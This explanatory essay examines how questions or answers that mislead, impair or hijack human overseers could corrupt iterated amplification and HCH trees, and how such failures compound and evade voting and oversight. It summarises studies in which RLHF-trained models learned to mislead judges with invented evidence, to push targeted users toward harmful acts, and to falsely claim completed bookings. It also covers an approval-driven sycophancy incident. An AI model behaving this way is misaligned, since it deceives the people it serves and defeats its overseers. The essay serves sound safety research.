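# Questions That Break Human Overseers in Amplification Trees

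## What is an amplification tree, and what would it mean for a question to break the person in it?

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems to do work that no person could check unaided. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei set out the standard version at OpenAI in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). A person answers a hard question by handing parts of it to assistants. A machine-learning model learns to imitate the resulting answers, and copies of that model become the assistants for the next, harder batch of questions. If the process works, the final model should answer roughly as a huge organisation made up of copies of the same careful person would.

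The plan relies on that person's honesty and good sense carrying over to the whole organisation, but their weak points carry over too. There may be questions that reliably lead a person to a false belief, distress them so badly that they can't think clearly, or persuade them to abandon the job. One person might never meet such a question in their lifetime, but a system that works through an enormous number of questions might, and every copy that received it would fail in the same way.

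### How the method works

Training a model requires some measure of how well it is doing. In Go, the rules determine who wins, and in photo labelling, a person can judge whether a label is right. Christiano and colleagues wanted to address tasks where neither method works, such as managing the security of a large computer network, because one person cannot take in enough of the material to judge the result. Developers in that position tend to use something measurable instead, like user-reported satisfaction, and a system that optimizes for it hard enough may end up manipulating users.

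Their method puts a person, H, together with several copies of the current model, X. H receives a question and writes a subquestion that would help answer it, and a copy of X answers the subquestion. H reads that answer and writes another subquestion. After a fixed number of these exchanges, H answers the original question. X then trains on the original questions and their final answers until it can give similar answers directly, without H or the subquestions. Training a fast model to reproduce the output of a slower process with many parts is called distillation. The cycle then repeats with the improved X as the assistant. To save H's time, a second model learns to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines answers, and it replaces H when producing training data for X in bulk.

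X starts out answering at random, so at first it can't help H and learns only what H can answer alone. Once X can answer those easy questions, H can use it to help answer slightly harder ones, and so on.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to denote the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. M is trained repeatedly to imitate Amp(M). If the imitation were perfect, the first trained model M₁ would behave like Amp(M₀), the second like Amp(Amp(M₀)), and the third like Amp(Amp(Amp(M₀))). The third would therefore behave like a person who consults assistants, each of whom behaves like a person consulting assistants, who behave like people with only the useless M₀ to consult. With three subquestions each, that makes 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 copies of the person. This arrangement is an amplification tree, and each copy, answering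 one question, is a node.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the splitting with a choice between two designs for a public transit system. The top node asks which design would be more useful, which would cost less, and what risks each carries. The node with the cost question asks about construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. The node with the construction question asks which projects are comparable, what they cost, and how this one differs. Suppose a node at the bottom receives only "What did comparable tram lines cost per kilometre?" It looks up some lines and returns a figure. Its parent adjusts the figure for a tunnel, the next node up decides how to weigh costs now against costs later, and the top node weighs the total against usefulness and risk. Several of these steps are deliberately left as value judgements, because X is supposed to learn the person's values from how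 they combine the pieces.

Now suppose the figure at the bottom is wrong by half. The node above sees the number but little or none of the reasoning behind it. Unless some node asked the same question in another way, the error ends up in the recommendation.

With no limit on depth, the tree becomes HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano defines it through a man named Hugh who has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if Hugh had the machine. Christiano proposed HCH in 2016 as his best precise specification of a person's "enlightened judgment", while granting that it had plenty of problems. Nobody could run it, because the number of copies of Hugh grows exponentially with depth, but it is useful for reasoning about safety. Amplification's safety depends on whether HCH would be safe and whether a trained model stays close enough to HCH. Questions that break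 people affect whether HCH itself would be safe, so they would remain a problem even if training worked perfectly.

### What people have built

Nobody appears to have built a deep amplification tree with people in it. In the 2018 experiments, a hand-coded algorithm took H's place on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the results did not show whether people can split up interesting real tasks. OpenAI's *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) applied the idea to a large, realistic task, but divided the work by a fixed scheme. Ought (2020), a research organisation, ran trees with human judges, at most two levels deep. In *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, Evans (2020) said the aim was to learn whether amplification and related approaches are viable; a commenter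 later asked what became of the work. By 2025 and 2026, most of the discussion had moved to "scalable" or "amplified" oversight, which Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, describe as combining humans and AI to supervise systems that surpass human experts. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) report that Google DeepMind's work in this area is mostly on debate, where AI systems argue against each other before a judge, and that the team has not yet published that empirical work. Hilton and Irving (2025), of the UK AI Security Institute, treat systematic human error as a weak point of debate too in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), pooling human and AI judgements gained 0.4 percentage points over AI alone. According to *Comprehension Audits to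 Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

### Random lapses and shared failures

Christiano expects a group of copies of himself to be corrigible, meaning that each copy honestly tries to help the group reach its goal and to help it notice and correct mistakes. Copies can still lapse, and he imagines that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. In principle, a tree can guard against such lapses because they occur independently. If ten copies are asked the same question, two of them are very unlikely to lapse at once, so the others can outvote the one that does. Combining copies to reduce random failures this way is called reliability amplification, and Christiano thinks it is probably possible.

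Then he imagines showing ten copies a clever argument for sabotaging the project. If it convinces one copy, it convinces all ten, and they vote unanimously for sabotage. Consulting more copies does not prevent this shared failure, because the input causes it and every copy has the same weakness. Christiano uses the term "security amplification" for the task of making a group harder to attack than any one member. His main proposal for it is to split questions into pieces so small that no node reads enough at once to be harmed.

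Hilton and Irving make the same distinction mathematically. They model the person as a function from questions to probability distributions over answers. Asking the same question many times and pooling the replies removes the noise, but it doesn't help when the person's most likely answer is wrong. Many real questions presumably fall between Christiano's two pictures and mislead, say, six copies in ten. A majority vote among many copies would then almost certainly be wrong, whereas it would almost always be right if the question misled only four in ten.

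The exemplar, H, is the person whose answers the tree copies, but H can also be any other process that produces the training answers, such as a group of researchers with software, written rules and outside advisers. In one version, each node works from a manual that a safety team has written and tested. A more extreme version replaces the person with a table of perhaps 100 million prepared questions, each with instructions for splitting it up. Procedures like these could well make the exemplar harder to fool, though the more the nodes rely on a manual, the more its writers need to have foreseen the problems. Failures would also still be shared, because the tree copies the team along with its checks, and a question that fools the team once will fool every copy that receives it. Replacing the team with a model may make this problem worse. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026)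 gives shared weights, data and training as reasons why AI outputs may be more correlated than human ones.

### Misled, impaired, hijacked

Christiano defines an attack as a sequence of messages that causes an agent to stop cooperating, where cooperating includes being honest, volunteering helpful information and following the other party's instructions. Udell uses "adversarial question" more narrowly, for a question that changes a researcher's mind about their goals so much that they stop answering in good faith. He worries that researchers in part of the tree could rebel and slant their answers to steer the nodes above them.

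Both definitions depend on loyalty. A node who sincerely believes a false answer and promptly reports it is still cooperating and has kept all their goals, but the node above still receives a wrong answer. A wider definition is more useful for judging whether to trust a tree's output. It counts any input that reliably makes a node answer badly as an adversarial question, whether or not anyone designed it. Such a question may mislead, impair or hijack the person who reads it.

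A misled node believes something false in good faith, as happened in Ought's experiment. Experts read a film review, made a claim about it and built a small tree of subclaims and supporting quotations. A second expert then added quotations in rebuttal. Each judge saw one step of the tree and rated how likely the claim was from the evidence shown. One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's *political statement* had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. Judges overlooked that none of the subclaims showed he was pleased because of the politics, when in fact he was pleased because of the film's artistic treatment of history.

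The judges often accepted false claims. Ought analysed 49 reviews, with 25 false claims among them, and for its study of errors it counted a claim as accepted only if roughly three-quarters of the judges found every step more likely true than not. Nine false claims passed. In eight of them, a substantial cause was that the judges failed to notice missing evidence. The judges disagreed widely with one another, so much of the error was noise, and Ought later thought that three of the nine claims were not clearly false. But the average rating for most steps was above 50% even when the experts considered the claim false, which suggests a shared bias towards belief that adding judges would not remove.

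The subanswers returned to a node can mislead the person there, just as the question can. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, had 416 people judge safety-related material, some of them with help from a model that split the task into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident of and left the rest to the person. With this help, pooled human accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but on the items that the same model got wrong when working alone, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The comparison is observational, so the help may not account for the whole drop. The result is still a concern for amplification, because people in the tree build their answers from what assistants tell them.

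An impaired node still wants to help and may start with no false beliefs, but distress makes them reason worse. Suppose a node has to decide whether two long testimonies of torture describe the same event. They skim the worst pages, miss the date that settles the question, and return an answer that looks like any other.

A hijacked node stops pursuing the task. Udell's most troubling case is a researcher whose powerful automated theorem prover returns a valid proof that, unless he acts in a certain way, someone will simulate many copies of him and torture them forever. He checks the proof, finds no error and gives in. Udell notes that nobody has yet met a convincing argument of this sort, but that people have explored very little of the space of possible arguments.

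The boundary of this third category is unclear, because a good person sometimes ought to drop the task. One reader of Udell's paper offered a contrived case in which the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the node knows that answering "42" will save the world while any other answer will doom it. A faithful copy of a decent person writes "42". By the definition used here, that node has stopped pursuing the assigned task, even though the exemplar might endorse the choice on reflection. A node with an excellent reason and a node with a terrible one can return the same strange answer, or a normal-looking one, and whoever asked may be unable to tell from outside the tree which kind of node produced it. Unlike a misled or impaired node, a hijacked node can also choose its answer for the effect it will have on the node above.

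## How does a rare human failure become likely in a very large tree?

Suppose each node has a small chance, p, of failing on the question it receives, and that one node's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely. One node gets through without failing with probability 1 − p, two nodes with probability (1 − p)², and N nodes with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one of the N nodes fails is what remains:

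1 − (1 − p)^N

If every node in a tree asks ten subquestions and there are six levels below the root, the tree has 1 + 10 + 100 + … + 1,000,000 = 1,111,111 nodes. If each node fails on one question in a million, the chance of at least one failure is about 67%. That chance passes 50% at roughly 693,000 nodes. HCH has no depth limit, so a failure somewhere in it is certain, however small each node's failure rate is.

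In Christiano's much smaller example of the same problem, ten weak decisions feed into one strong decision. Each weak decision has an independent 1% chance of being bad, and any bad one spoils the result, so the strong decision is bad about 9.6% of the time. The group may be more capable than any of its members, but it is nearly ten times as likely to fail. Repeating the process several times could quickly push the failure rate towards 100%, even if it starts out tiny.

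The one-in-a-million failure rate is only a placeholder. It resembles Christiano's guess about sudden urges to do harm, but people are probably misled far more often. Ought's judges accepted enough false claims to suggest this, even allowing for the experts who argued for those claims. At 1% per node, the same tree would contain about 11,000 failures, so the outcome would depend on what happens to the bad answers afterwards.

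### What reaches the root

Whoever asked the original question sees only the root's answer, and a mistake six levels down may never affect that answer. If a tram cost is wrong by half, the overseer who receives it might notice that it conflicts with another figure. Or the choice between the two transit designs might not depend on cost.

A simple model, offered purely as an illustration, separates failure somewhere from failure at the root. Let x be the chance that a node at one level returns a bad answer, b the number of children each parent has, and q the chance that a bad answer from a child corrupts the parent's own answer. A given child then corrupts the parent with probability qx. The parent returns a good answer only if it doesn't fail by itself and none of its b children corrupts it, so its chance of returning a bad answer is

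x' = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − qx)^b

Nodes at the bottom have no children, so x equals p there. Applying the formula once for each level above gives the chance of failure at the root. The results below are for ten children per node and a p of one in a million.

| Chance that a bad answer corrupts the parent (q) | b × q | Root failure, six levels below the root | Root failure, unlimited depth |
|---|---|---|---|
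| 0.05 | 0.5 | 2 in a million | 2 in a million |
| 0.1 | 1 | 7 in a million | about 0.15% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 127 in a million | about 84% |
| 0.5 | 5 | about 1.9% | about 99.9% |
| 1 | 10 | about 67% | 100% |

In the bottom row, every bad answer corrupts its parent, so one failure anywhere makes the root fail, and the root's chance of failure is the 67% from the first formula. In the top row, the same tree has a 67% chance of containing a failure, but the root is only about twice as likely to fail as a single person working alone.

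The product bq determines which of these happens. A node's failure reaches the root only if a bad answer would get through every link between them. On average, this is true of bq nodes at the first level, (bq)² at the second, and so on. With q at 0.05, these averages halve at each level, starting from a half, and add up to just under two nodes including the root. With q at 0.2, they double at each level, from 2 to 64, and add up to 127 nodes including the root. The root's chance of failure is roughly p times this total, as long as the result is small.

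The threshold is therefore bq = 1. When bq is below 1, root failure stays near p/(1 − bq) however deep the tree is. When bq is above 1, each added level multiplies root failure by about bq until it approaches a ceiling. At bq = 2 the ceiling is about 84%, because in the other 16% of cases the open links end at some level, and no failure below that level can reach the root.

With q at 0.2, the tree needs nineteen levels before the root fails more than half the time. Such a tree would have over ten billion billion nodes, so nobody could run it directly. But each round of distillation adds a level to the tree that the model imitates, and nineteen rounds of training is plausible. If nothing corrected the errors between rounds, a model could in principle reach that failure rate without anybody running more than one level of the tree at a time.

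To stay below the threshold, parents have to neutralise more than nine in ten bad answers with ten subquestions per node, and more than two in three with three. This is easier for a parent who takes the median of ten independent estimates, which can tolerate several bad ones, than for a parent who assembles a ten-step proof, which fails if they miss one error. A single value of q also does not distinguish an honest mistake from an answer that a hijacked node has chosen to influence its parent.

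Experiments with language models give some idea of how q behaves in practice. *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (2025) describes a method in which a model splits a problem, solves the parts and merges the solutions. In one example, the model makes a mistake on a small subproblem, and the mistake carries through to the final answer. In another, the model leaves data out when it writes a subproblem, and the mistake spreads to a second subproblem before the final merge repairs it. With generic examples in the prompt, accuracy on each kind of step stayed at or above 92%, but enough errors reached the final answer that accuracy on the whole problem fell from 93% to 71% as problem size grew from 5 to 20.

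*FoE* (2026) uses similar mathematics for errors within a single model's reasoning. It treats an early error as producing some average number of further errors when the model reuses faulty work, each of which can produce more in the same way. Reducing either the number of early errors or the average number that each error produces leads to fewer later errors. The equivalents for an amplification tree are lowering p, by choosing and training the exemplar well, and lowering q, by getting parents to check what they receive.

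*Odds Law* (2026) calculates how much checking would be enough in the harshest case, where one wrong node ruins the whole tree. If each of N nodes errs with probability at most η after checking, the chance of any error is at most Nη. Keeping that chance to 1% in a tree of 1,111,111 nodes would require an error rate of about nine in a billion per node. Repeated checks can in theory reach this rate, even though it seems hopeless for people, provided that each check gives some information about whether the answer is right. According to *Odds Law*, recursion can stay reliable at any depth if and only if such a check exists.

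### When failures are not independent

All of these figures except the Nη limit assume that nodes fail independently. In practice, errors tend to cluster. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) measured how often a language model lost track of a problem's state while reasoning step by step, and found an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. Nodes in a tree are better separated than steps in one line of reasoning, because a parent may see only a child's final answer. But the nodes are all the same person working on parts of the same problem, so their errors may still cluster.

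For a given average failure rate, clustering lowers the chance that a run contains any failure, because the failures are concentrated in fewer runs. In the extreme case, all 1,111,111 nodes fail together in one run in a million and none fail in the other runs, so the chance of a failure somewhere drops from 67% to one in a million. The 67% is therefore not a lower bound. But redundancy is useless in this extreme case, because when one node fails, every copy that could outvote it fails too.

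### How voting reduces random failures

Reliability amplification is meant to lower p by having several copies do each job. In Christiano's version, three copies discuss a question and each proposes an answer. Each copy then approves any number of the three proposals, and the group picks at random among those with the most approvals.

Let ε be the chance that a single copy goes bad. The group has no defence if two or three copies are bad, which happens with probability 3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³, or about 3ε² when ε is small. A 1% failure rate falls to 0.03%, and a rate of one in a million falls to three in a trillion. If every node in the large tree worked this way, the chance of any failure would fall from 67% to about three in a million.

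To reach a failure rate of 3ε², the two good copies must win whenever only one of the three is bad. Exactly one copy is bad with probability about 3ε, so picking a proposal at random in those cases would leave the failure rate unchanged at ε. The improvement comes entirely from the good copies recognising each other's answers as sound. If they can do this only somewhat better than chance, the failure rate falls by a constant factor instead of being squared, and the group has to repeat the procedure to get it low.

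Voting also has to remove failures faster than combining answers adds them. Suppose that each round of amplification combines ten answers, any of which can spoil the result, and then takes a three-way vote. Combining the answers raises the failure rate from ε to about 10ε, and the vote changes that to about 3(10ε)², or 300ε². Starting from 0.1%, the failure rate falls to 0.03% after one round and 0.003% after two. Starting from 1%, it rises to about 2.6% and then 13%. In this example, repeated rounds make failures rarer only if the exemplar's initial failure rate is below roughly a third of one per cent.

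Engineers have known of this kind of threshold since the 1950s. In 1952, John von Neumann asked how to build a dependable computer from logic gates that sometimes give the wrong output. His method alternates layers that do the computation with layers that correct errors, in which a gate takes the majority of three copies of each result. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, give the history. The majority gates are themselves faulty, so if a gate errs with probability ε and its three inputs are each wrong with probability a, its output is wrong with probability

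(1 − ε)(a³ + 3a²(1 − a)) + ε((1 − a)³ + 3a(1 − a)²)

A majority gate gives a wrong output if it works but most of its inputs are wrong, or if most of its inputs are right but it reverses the result. Von Neumann showed that reliable computation is possible when ε, the probability that a gate reverses its result, is below 0.0073. He also saw that his method fails once ε reaches 1/6, because the output is then less reliable than the inputs. Hajek and Weller proved in 1991 that 1/6 is the exact limit for tree-shaped circuits of three-input gates, whatever the design. Evans and Schulman extended the result to gates with any odd number of inputs. With five inputs, the limit is about 23%.

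These results are somewhat encouraging for amplification trees, because they show that a reliable system of any size can be built from unreliable parts, as long as each part's error rate is low enough. But they assume that noise affects each gate independently, and a gate has only two possible outputs, so two working gates with the same inputs always agree.

People answering open questions lack that advantage, which is the first of three complications Christiano raises. Suppose a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks one at random. Unless the copies with good answers can agree on a shared one, nothing distinguishes the bad answer from the rest, and voting can't get the failure rate below 1%. If the job has several steps, the copies also have to agree on a plan. Otherwise the first vote commits the group to one copy's plan, and if that copy later fails, the others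 don't know how to continue. Alternatively, every copy can pursue its own plan with its own subquestions. If three copies answer every question, a tree with six levels below the root then needs 3⁷, or 2,187, times as many nodes at the bottom.

The second complication is unequal ability. A vote among three members can limit the harm done by one bad member who is no more capable than the other two. A much more capable bad member could have more influence on the discussion than its one vote gives it. Even if the other two never accept its proposal, it can sway the choice between their proposals towards one with a flaw too subtle for them to see. Exact copies of one person are equally able, so this matters mainly when trained models replace the people at the nodes.

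Copies that have to argue about proposals and criticise each other's work have less time to think about their own answers. Reliability amplification therefore reduces capability somewhat, just as splitting up the work somewhat reduces reliability. The scheme makes progress only if splitting adds more capability than is lost in restoring reliability. Christiano considered this quite plausible but not certain, and wrote that if reliability amplification works badly, cascading failures could be fatal to the attempt to build a powerful, trustworthy agent out of weak ones.

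Voting has worked at scale on a task where most of these complications are absent. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a small language model solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and a model that errs on 1% of moves should make its first error after about a hundred. They gave each move to a separate call of the model, which saw only the current position, the previous move and a fixed strategy. For each move, they sampled answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. The system made all the moves without an error.

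Suppose a single attempt is right with probability r, and there is only one possible wrong answer. If voting continues until one answer leads by k votes, the right answer wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − r)/r)^k). At r = 99%, a margin of four gives about a 1% chance of any error over the whole puzzle. The margin needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only a slightly larger margin. But the puzzle is well suited to voting, because each move has one correct answer, software can count identical votes, and the researchers supplied the strategy. They leave the harder job of devising plans and subtasks mostly to future work, though they report promising early results on multiplying large numbers.

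### Why more copies do not help with a shared failure

When a question misleads six copies in ten, the vote quickly becomes less accurate as the required margin grows. Under the formula for the Towers of Hanoi vote, a margin of three votes picks the right answer 23% of the time, and a margin of ten picks it less than 2% of the time.

Now take a simple majority vote among three copies of a person, on a question that misleads each of them 90% of the time. The majority is wrong if all three are misled or if exactly two are:

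0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972

The group is wrong 97.2% of the time, compared with 90% for one copy working alone. Voting makes the answer slightly less reliable but also makes it look better supported, because the verdict is unanimous in nearly three-quarters of cases. A parent who takes agreement as a sign of quality will trust these answers more than ones on which honest copies disagreed.

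Meyerson and colleagues met a mild form of this problem. In an early test on 10,000 moves, two separate runs never erred on the same move, which suggested that the errors were independent. Over the full million moves, however, when the system accepted overlong answers and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong much more often than independence would predict. Discarding such answers removed some of these double errors, but a few positions still had unusually high error rates for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting to settle. Meyerson and colleagues warn that a single step of this kind can make a long task fail. Their filter worked because a confused model often produced overlong answers. It would miss the short, tidy answer that a person misled in good faith may write.

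Much of the practical advice on redundancy addresses random errors and overlooks errors that every copy shares. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, illustrates reliability amplification with three instances of the same language model analysing the same patient's symptoms. This protects against an occasional slip, but if the combination of symptoms misleads the model, all three instances will probably misread it. The same limit applies when the copies act as checkers. In Watts and Sokol's *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, language-model checkers vote on whether an answer is acceptable, and the system generates a new one if too few approve. Raising the approval threshold removes answers that a checker passes by accident, but does little about answers that the checkers reliably find convincing. Generating new answers until one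 passes also weakly selects for these convincing answers. A checker who shares the weakness isn't informative on that question in the sense that *Odds Law* requires, so repeating the check adds nothing. A panel of different people may do better if their weaknesses differ.

The same average failure rate can come from random lapses or from specific questions that always cause a failure. Suppose one exemplar lapses at random on one question in a million, while another always fails on a fixed one-millionth of questions and never on the rest. A tester who asks each question only once would find the same failure rate for both, and a tree of 1,111,111 different questions drawn at random would have the same 67% chance of containing a failure. Three-way voting lowers the first exemplar's rate to three in a trillion but leaves the second's at one in a million. The second exemplar's failure rate within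 a tree depends on how often the bad questions come up, which may be more or less than one in a million because the tree generates its own subquestions instead of drawing them at random.

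## How could a tree produce harmful questions when nobody intends it to?

Most of the questions in an amplification tree come from its own nodes, who are honest people trying to help. A harmful question can still arise in four ways, where "question" means anything a node reads, including answers from the nodes below it. The tree may cover so many subjects that it reaches some where nobody knows how the exemplar will cope. It may generate many candidates and keep the ones the exemplar likes best. A node may run a program that searches a huge space and then read the output. Or a node may read something written by a person outside the tree.

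### Breadth

Christiano once guessed that a tree with ten levels, ten subquestions per node and a day of work at each node might be roughly enough to take a person from no calculus to general relativity, though he said most people were less optimistic. Such a tree contains more than a billion days of work. Someone who works 250 days a year for forty years works 10,000 days, so answering one question with this tree would take as much work as 100,000 people do in their careers.

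The exemplar's reputation for good judgement is based on a far smaller sample of questions. That sample is also unrepresentative, because people mostly think about things that other people have already thought about. Udell compares this to a program that learns to spot bone tumours in X-rays from a single hospital. If the program relies on a faint tint that the hospital's machine leaves on its images, it may be useless at the next hospital. A person's good judgement might similarly depend on something that ordinary questions have in common. For example, trusting a detailed and consistent story works well as long as few people bother to invent one. Nobody would discover the dependence until the tree produced a question where the habit failed.

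Breadth alone leads the tree to harmful questions only as often as they occur among the new questions it explores. In another of Udell's comparisons, someone who picks library books at random is much less likely to convert to a new ideology than someone who reads the same number on an activist's advice.

Each node's question depends on its parent's, so small human tendencies can build up on the way down the tree. One commenter on Udell's paper had analysed HCH in terms of attractors, which are kinds of message that lead the recipient to send another of the same kind. For example, a person who reads a very sad question may write sad subquestions. A way of framing the problem, a good joke, a conspiracy theory or an argument for working on something else can spread in the same way. If one person changes the message slightly, the next person's ordinary habits tend to restore the pattern.

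Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the exemplar introduces an unhelpful framing 10% of the time when a question is neutral, but keeps the framing 95% of the time when the question already contains it. If x is the share of nodes using the framing at one level, the share at the next level is 0.95x + 0.1(1 − x). Starting from 10% at the root, the share reaches about 45% six levels down and approaches two-thirds in deeper trees. A tester who gave the exemplar only neutral questions would see the framing only 10% of the time.

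### Selection

Nodes often have to choose between candidates. A node might ask ten assistants for a plan and keep the best, or redraft a subquestion until it looks right. Each choice favours text that the exemplar approves of, whether it is good or only looks good.

When someone picks the highest-rated of n options, a larger n selects more strongly for errors that raise the rating. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (Turner and Baker, 2022) applies it to AI systems that search for plans a judge will rate highly.

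Suppose that one candidate in 10,000 has a flaw that fools the judge and makes it score higher than any sound candidate. The best of n candidates is then a fooling one whenever the batch contains at least one, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n

Selection pressure can be measured in bits. Each halving of the candidates counts as one bit, so choosing one of n candidates applies log₂ n bits.

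| Candidates considered (n) | Selection pressure | Chance that the winner fools the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 bits | 0.1% |
| 100 | 6.6 bits | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10 bits | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 13.3 bits | 63% |
| 100,000 | 16.6 bits | 99.995% |

The formula is the same as for a failure somewhere in a large tree, but the consequences are worse because the parent discards the other 9,999 candidates and passes on the bad one.

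The search through 10,000 candidates can be spread across many nodes. Suppose 10,000 nodes at the bottom each propose a plan, and every parent above them keeps the best of ten. After four levels, one plan is left. Because the parents are copies of one person, a plan that exploits a fixed weakness in that person wins every round, so the chance that such a plan reaches the top is still 63%.

The calculation assumes that fooling candidates outscore all the sound ones. If one sound candidate in 100 scores just as highly, and the judge picks at random among the top scorers, the winner is a fooling one only about 1% of the time, however large n becomes. So the danger depends on whether most of the highest ratings come from errors or from real merit. This is an argument for asking judges only whether a candidate is good enough. Turner and Baker consider capping ratings in this way. They accept that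 some good plans might then get full marks, but suspect that plenty of bad plans would too. A judge could also distrust unusually high ratings, which is a standard correction for the optimizer's curse. That works if the judge has a good estimate of their own errors, but a wide enough search will tend to find cases where that estimate is badly wrong.

Turner and Baker worry about systems that search an enormous space of plans for the one with the highest rating. Small searches don't worry them, because someone who chooses between three research directions in a bad mood may pick the wrong one, but the mistake is unlikely to be disastrous. One of their examples of a large search is close to an amplification tree. In it, amplified humans spend 5,000 years working out how many diamonds a plan would produce. Turner and Baker argue that some long sequence of actions would impair all of these judges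 and make them stop early and write down a huge number. This makes it plausible that such a plan exists, but Turner and Baker don't estimate how much searching it would take to find one.

### What happens when people train models on approval

Training a language model on human approval is selection on a much larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training strengthens whatever behaviour gets high predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model more accurate or only more convincing.

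In Wen and colleagues' reading task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose one of two possible answers to a question, and argued for it. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The researchers ran this task with two reward models. One was trained on people's ratings of similar arguments, and the other on comparisons of chatbots by users of a public website. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. To approximate human approval in this task, the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because a pilot study had found that people mostly relied on a few simple tests. In both tasks, the judges earned more money for correct verdicts.

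| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval after training | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, chatbot comparisons | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate. Wen and colleagues measured how often judges accepted wrong answers using only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase in acceptance doesn't come from a change in which questions it failed. In the reading task, acceptance rose from below half to above half, and voting starts to do harm once acceptance passes half.

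Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. After training, they invented more convincing statistics, chose quotations that favoured the wrong answer and kept their arguments consistent. Their programs became harder to read, and some incorrect ones passed every test that the judges wrote. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't taking less care. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead of approval, the model became more accurate and its mistakes misled people far less often. The gap between approval and correctness therefore seems to have caused the problem.

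These were small models, with about seven billion parameters, and three minutes isn't long to check a claim against such a long passage. The correct answers came from people who read without a time limit, so readers with enough time could evidently find them. A node with a whole day would presumably do better. But nodes high in a tree judge work that they couldn't fully check in the time they have, which puts them in much the same position as Wen and colleagues' hurried judges.

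Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found more extreme behaviour, though with users simulated by other language models. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on these users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging harmful behaviour, such as drug use or theft, in users who talked about being tempted and rewarded encouragement. By then, in a separate setting, it was also claiming to have booked a ticket when the attempt had returned an error that the user couldn't see.

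Williams and colleagues then changed the counselling setting so that only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from background details and encouraged them, but gave the others appropriate advice. It scored the same as before training on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. When another model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about its bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling.

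The researchers designed the susceptible users, so the experiment doesn't show how common such people are. It does show that a model can learn through training to find and exploit a small weakness while behaving well everywhere else. In an amplification tree, the weakness might be the 2% of topics on which the exemplar is gullible. Williams and colleagues expect paid raters to be harder to exploit than ordinary users, because a model usually has no information about who will rate its answer and can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. A tree trained on its exemplar's approval would lose that protection, because one person would give all the ratings.

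Something similar happened with ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

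OpenAI had the chance to catch this before release. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but it did well with users in trials and the company launched it. Those trials relied on the same sort of approval as the new reward, so they were poor at detecting a model that had become too good at winning approval. The episode is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, was that each change had looked beneficial alone and that the combination may have caused the problem.

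All of this evidence concerns answers that please or mislead people. It does not show that training on approval produces text that impairs readers or takes control of them. It also applies most directly to trees that select or train on approval. Standard amplification trains by imitation, which does not reward an answer for being more persuasive. The nodes' own choices can still introduce selection, as can a developer who adds an approval reward because imitation alone performs poorly.

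### Automated search

People come up with new ideas slowly, and most are close to old ones. Programs aren't limited in this way, so a node who runs one may read something no person would have thought of. In Udell's theorem-prover case, the node was only checking his formal models for unforeseen bad consequences when the prover returned its threat. Udell reasons that human thinking must be an inefficient way to find such dangerous texts, since people have produced few of them in all of history. Their rarity so far therefore doesn't show that a computer search is unlikely to find them.

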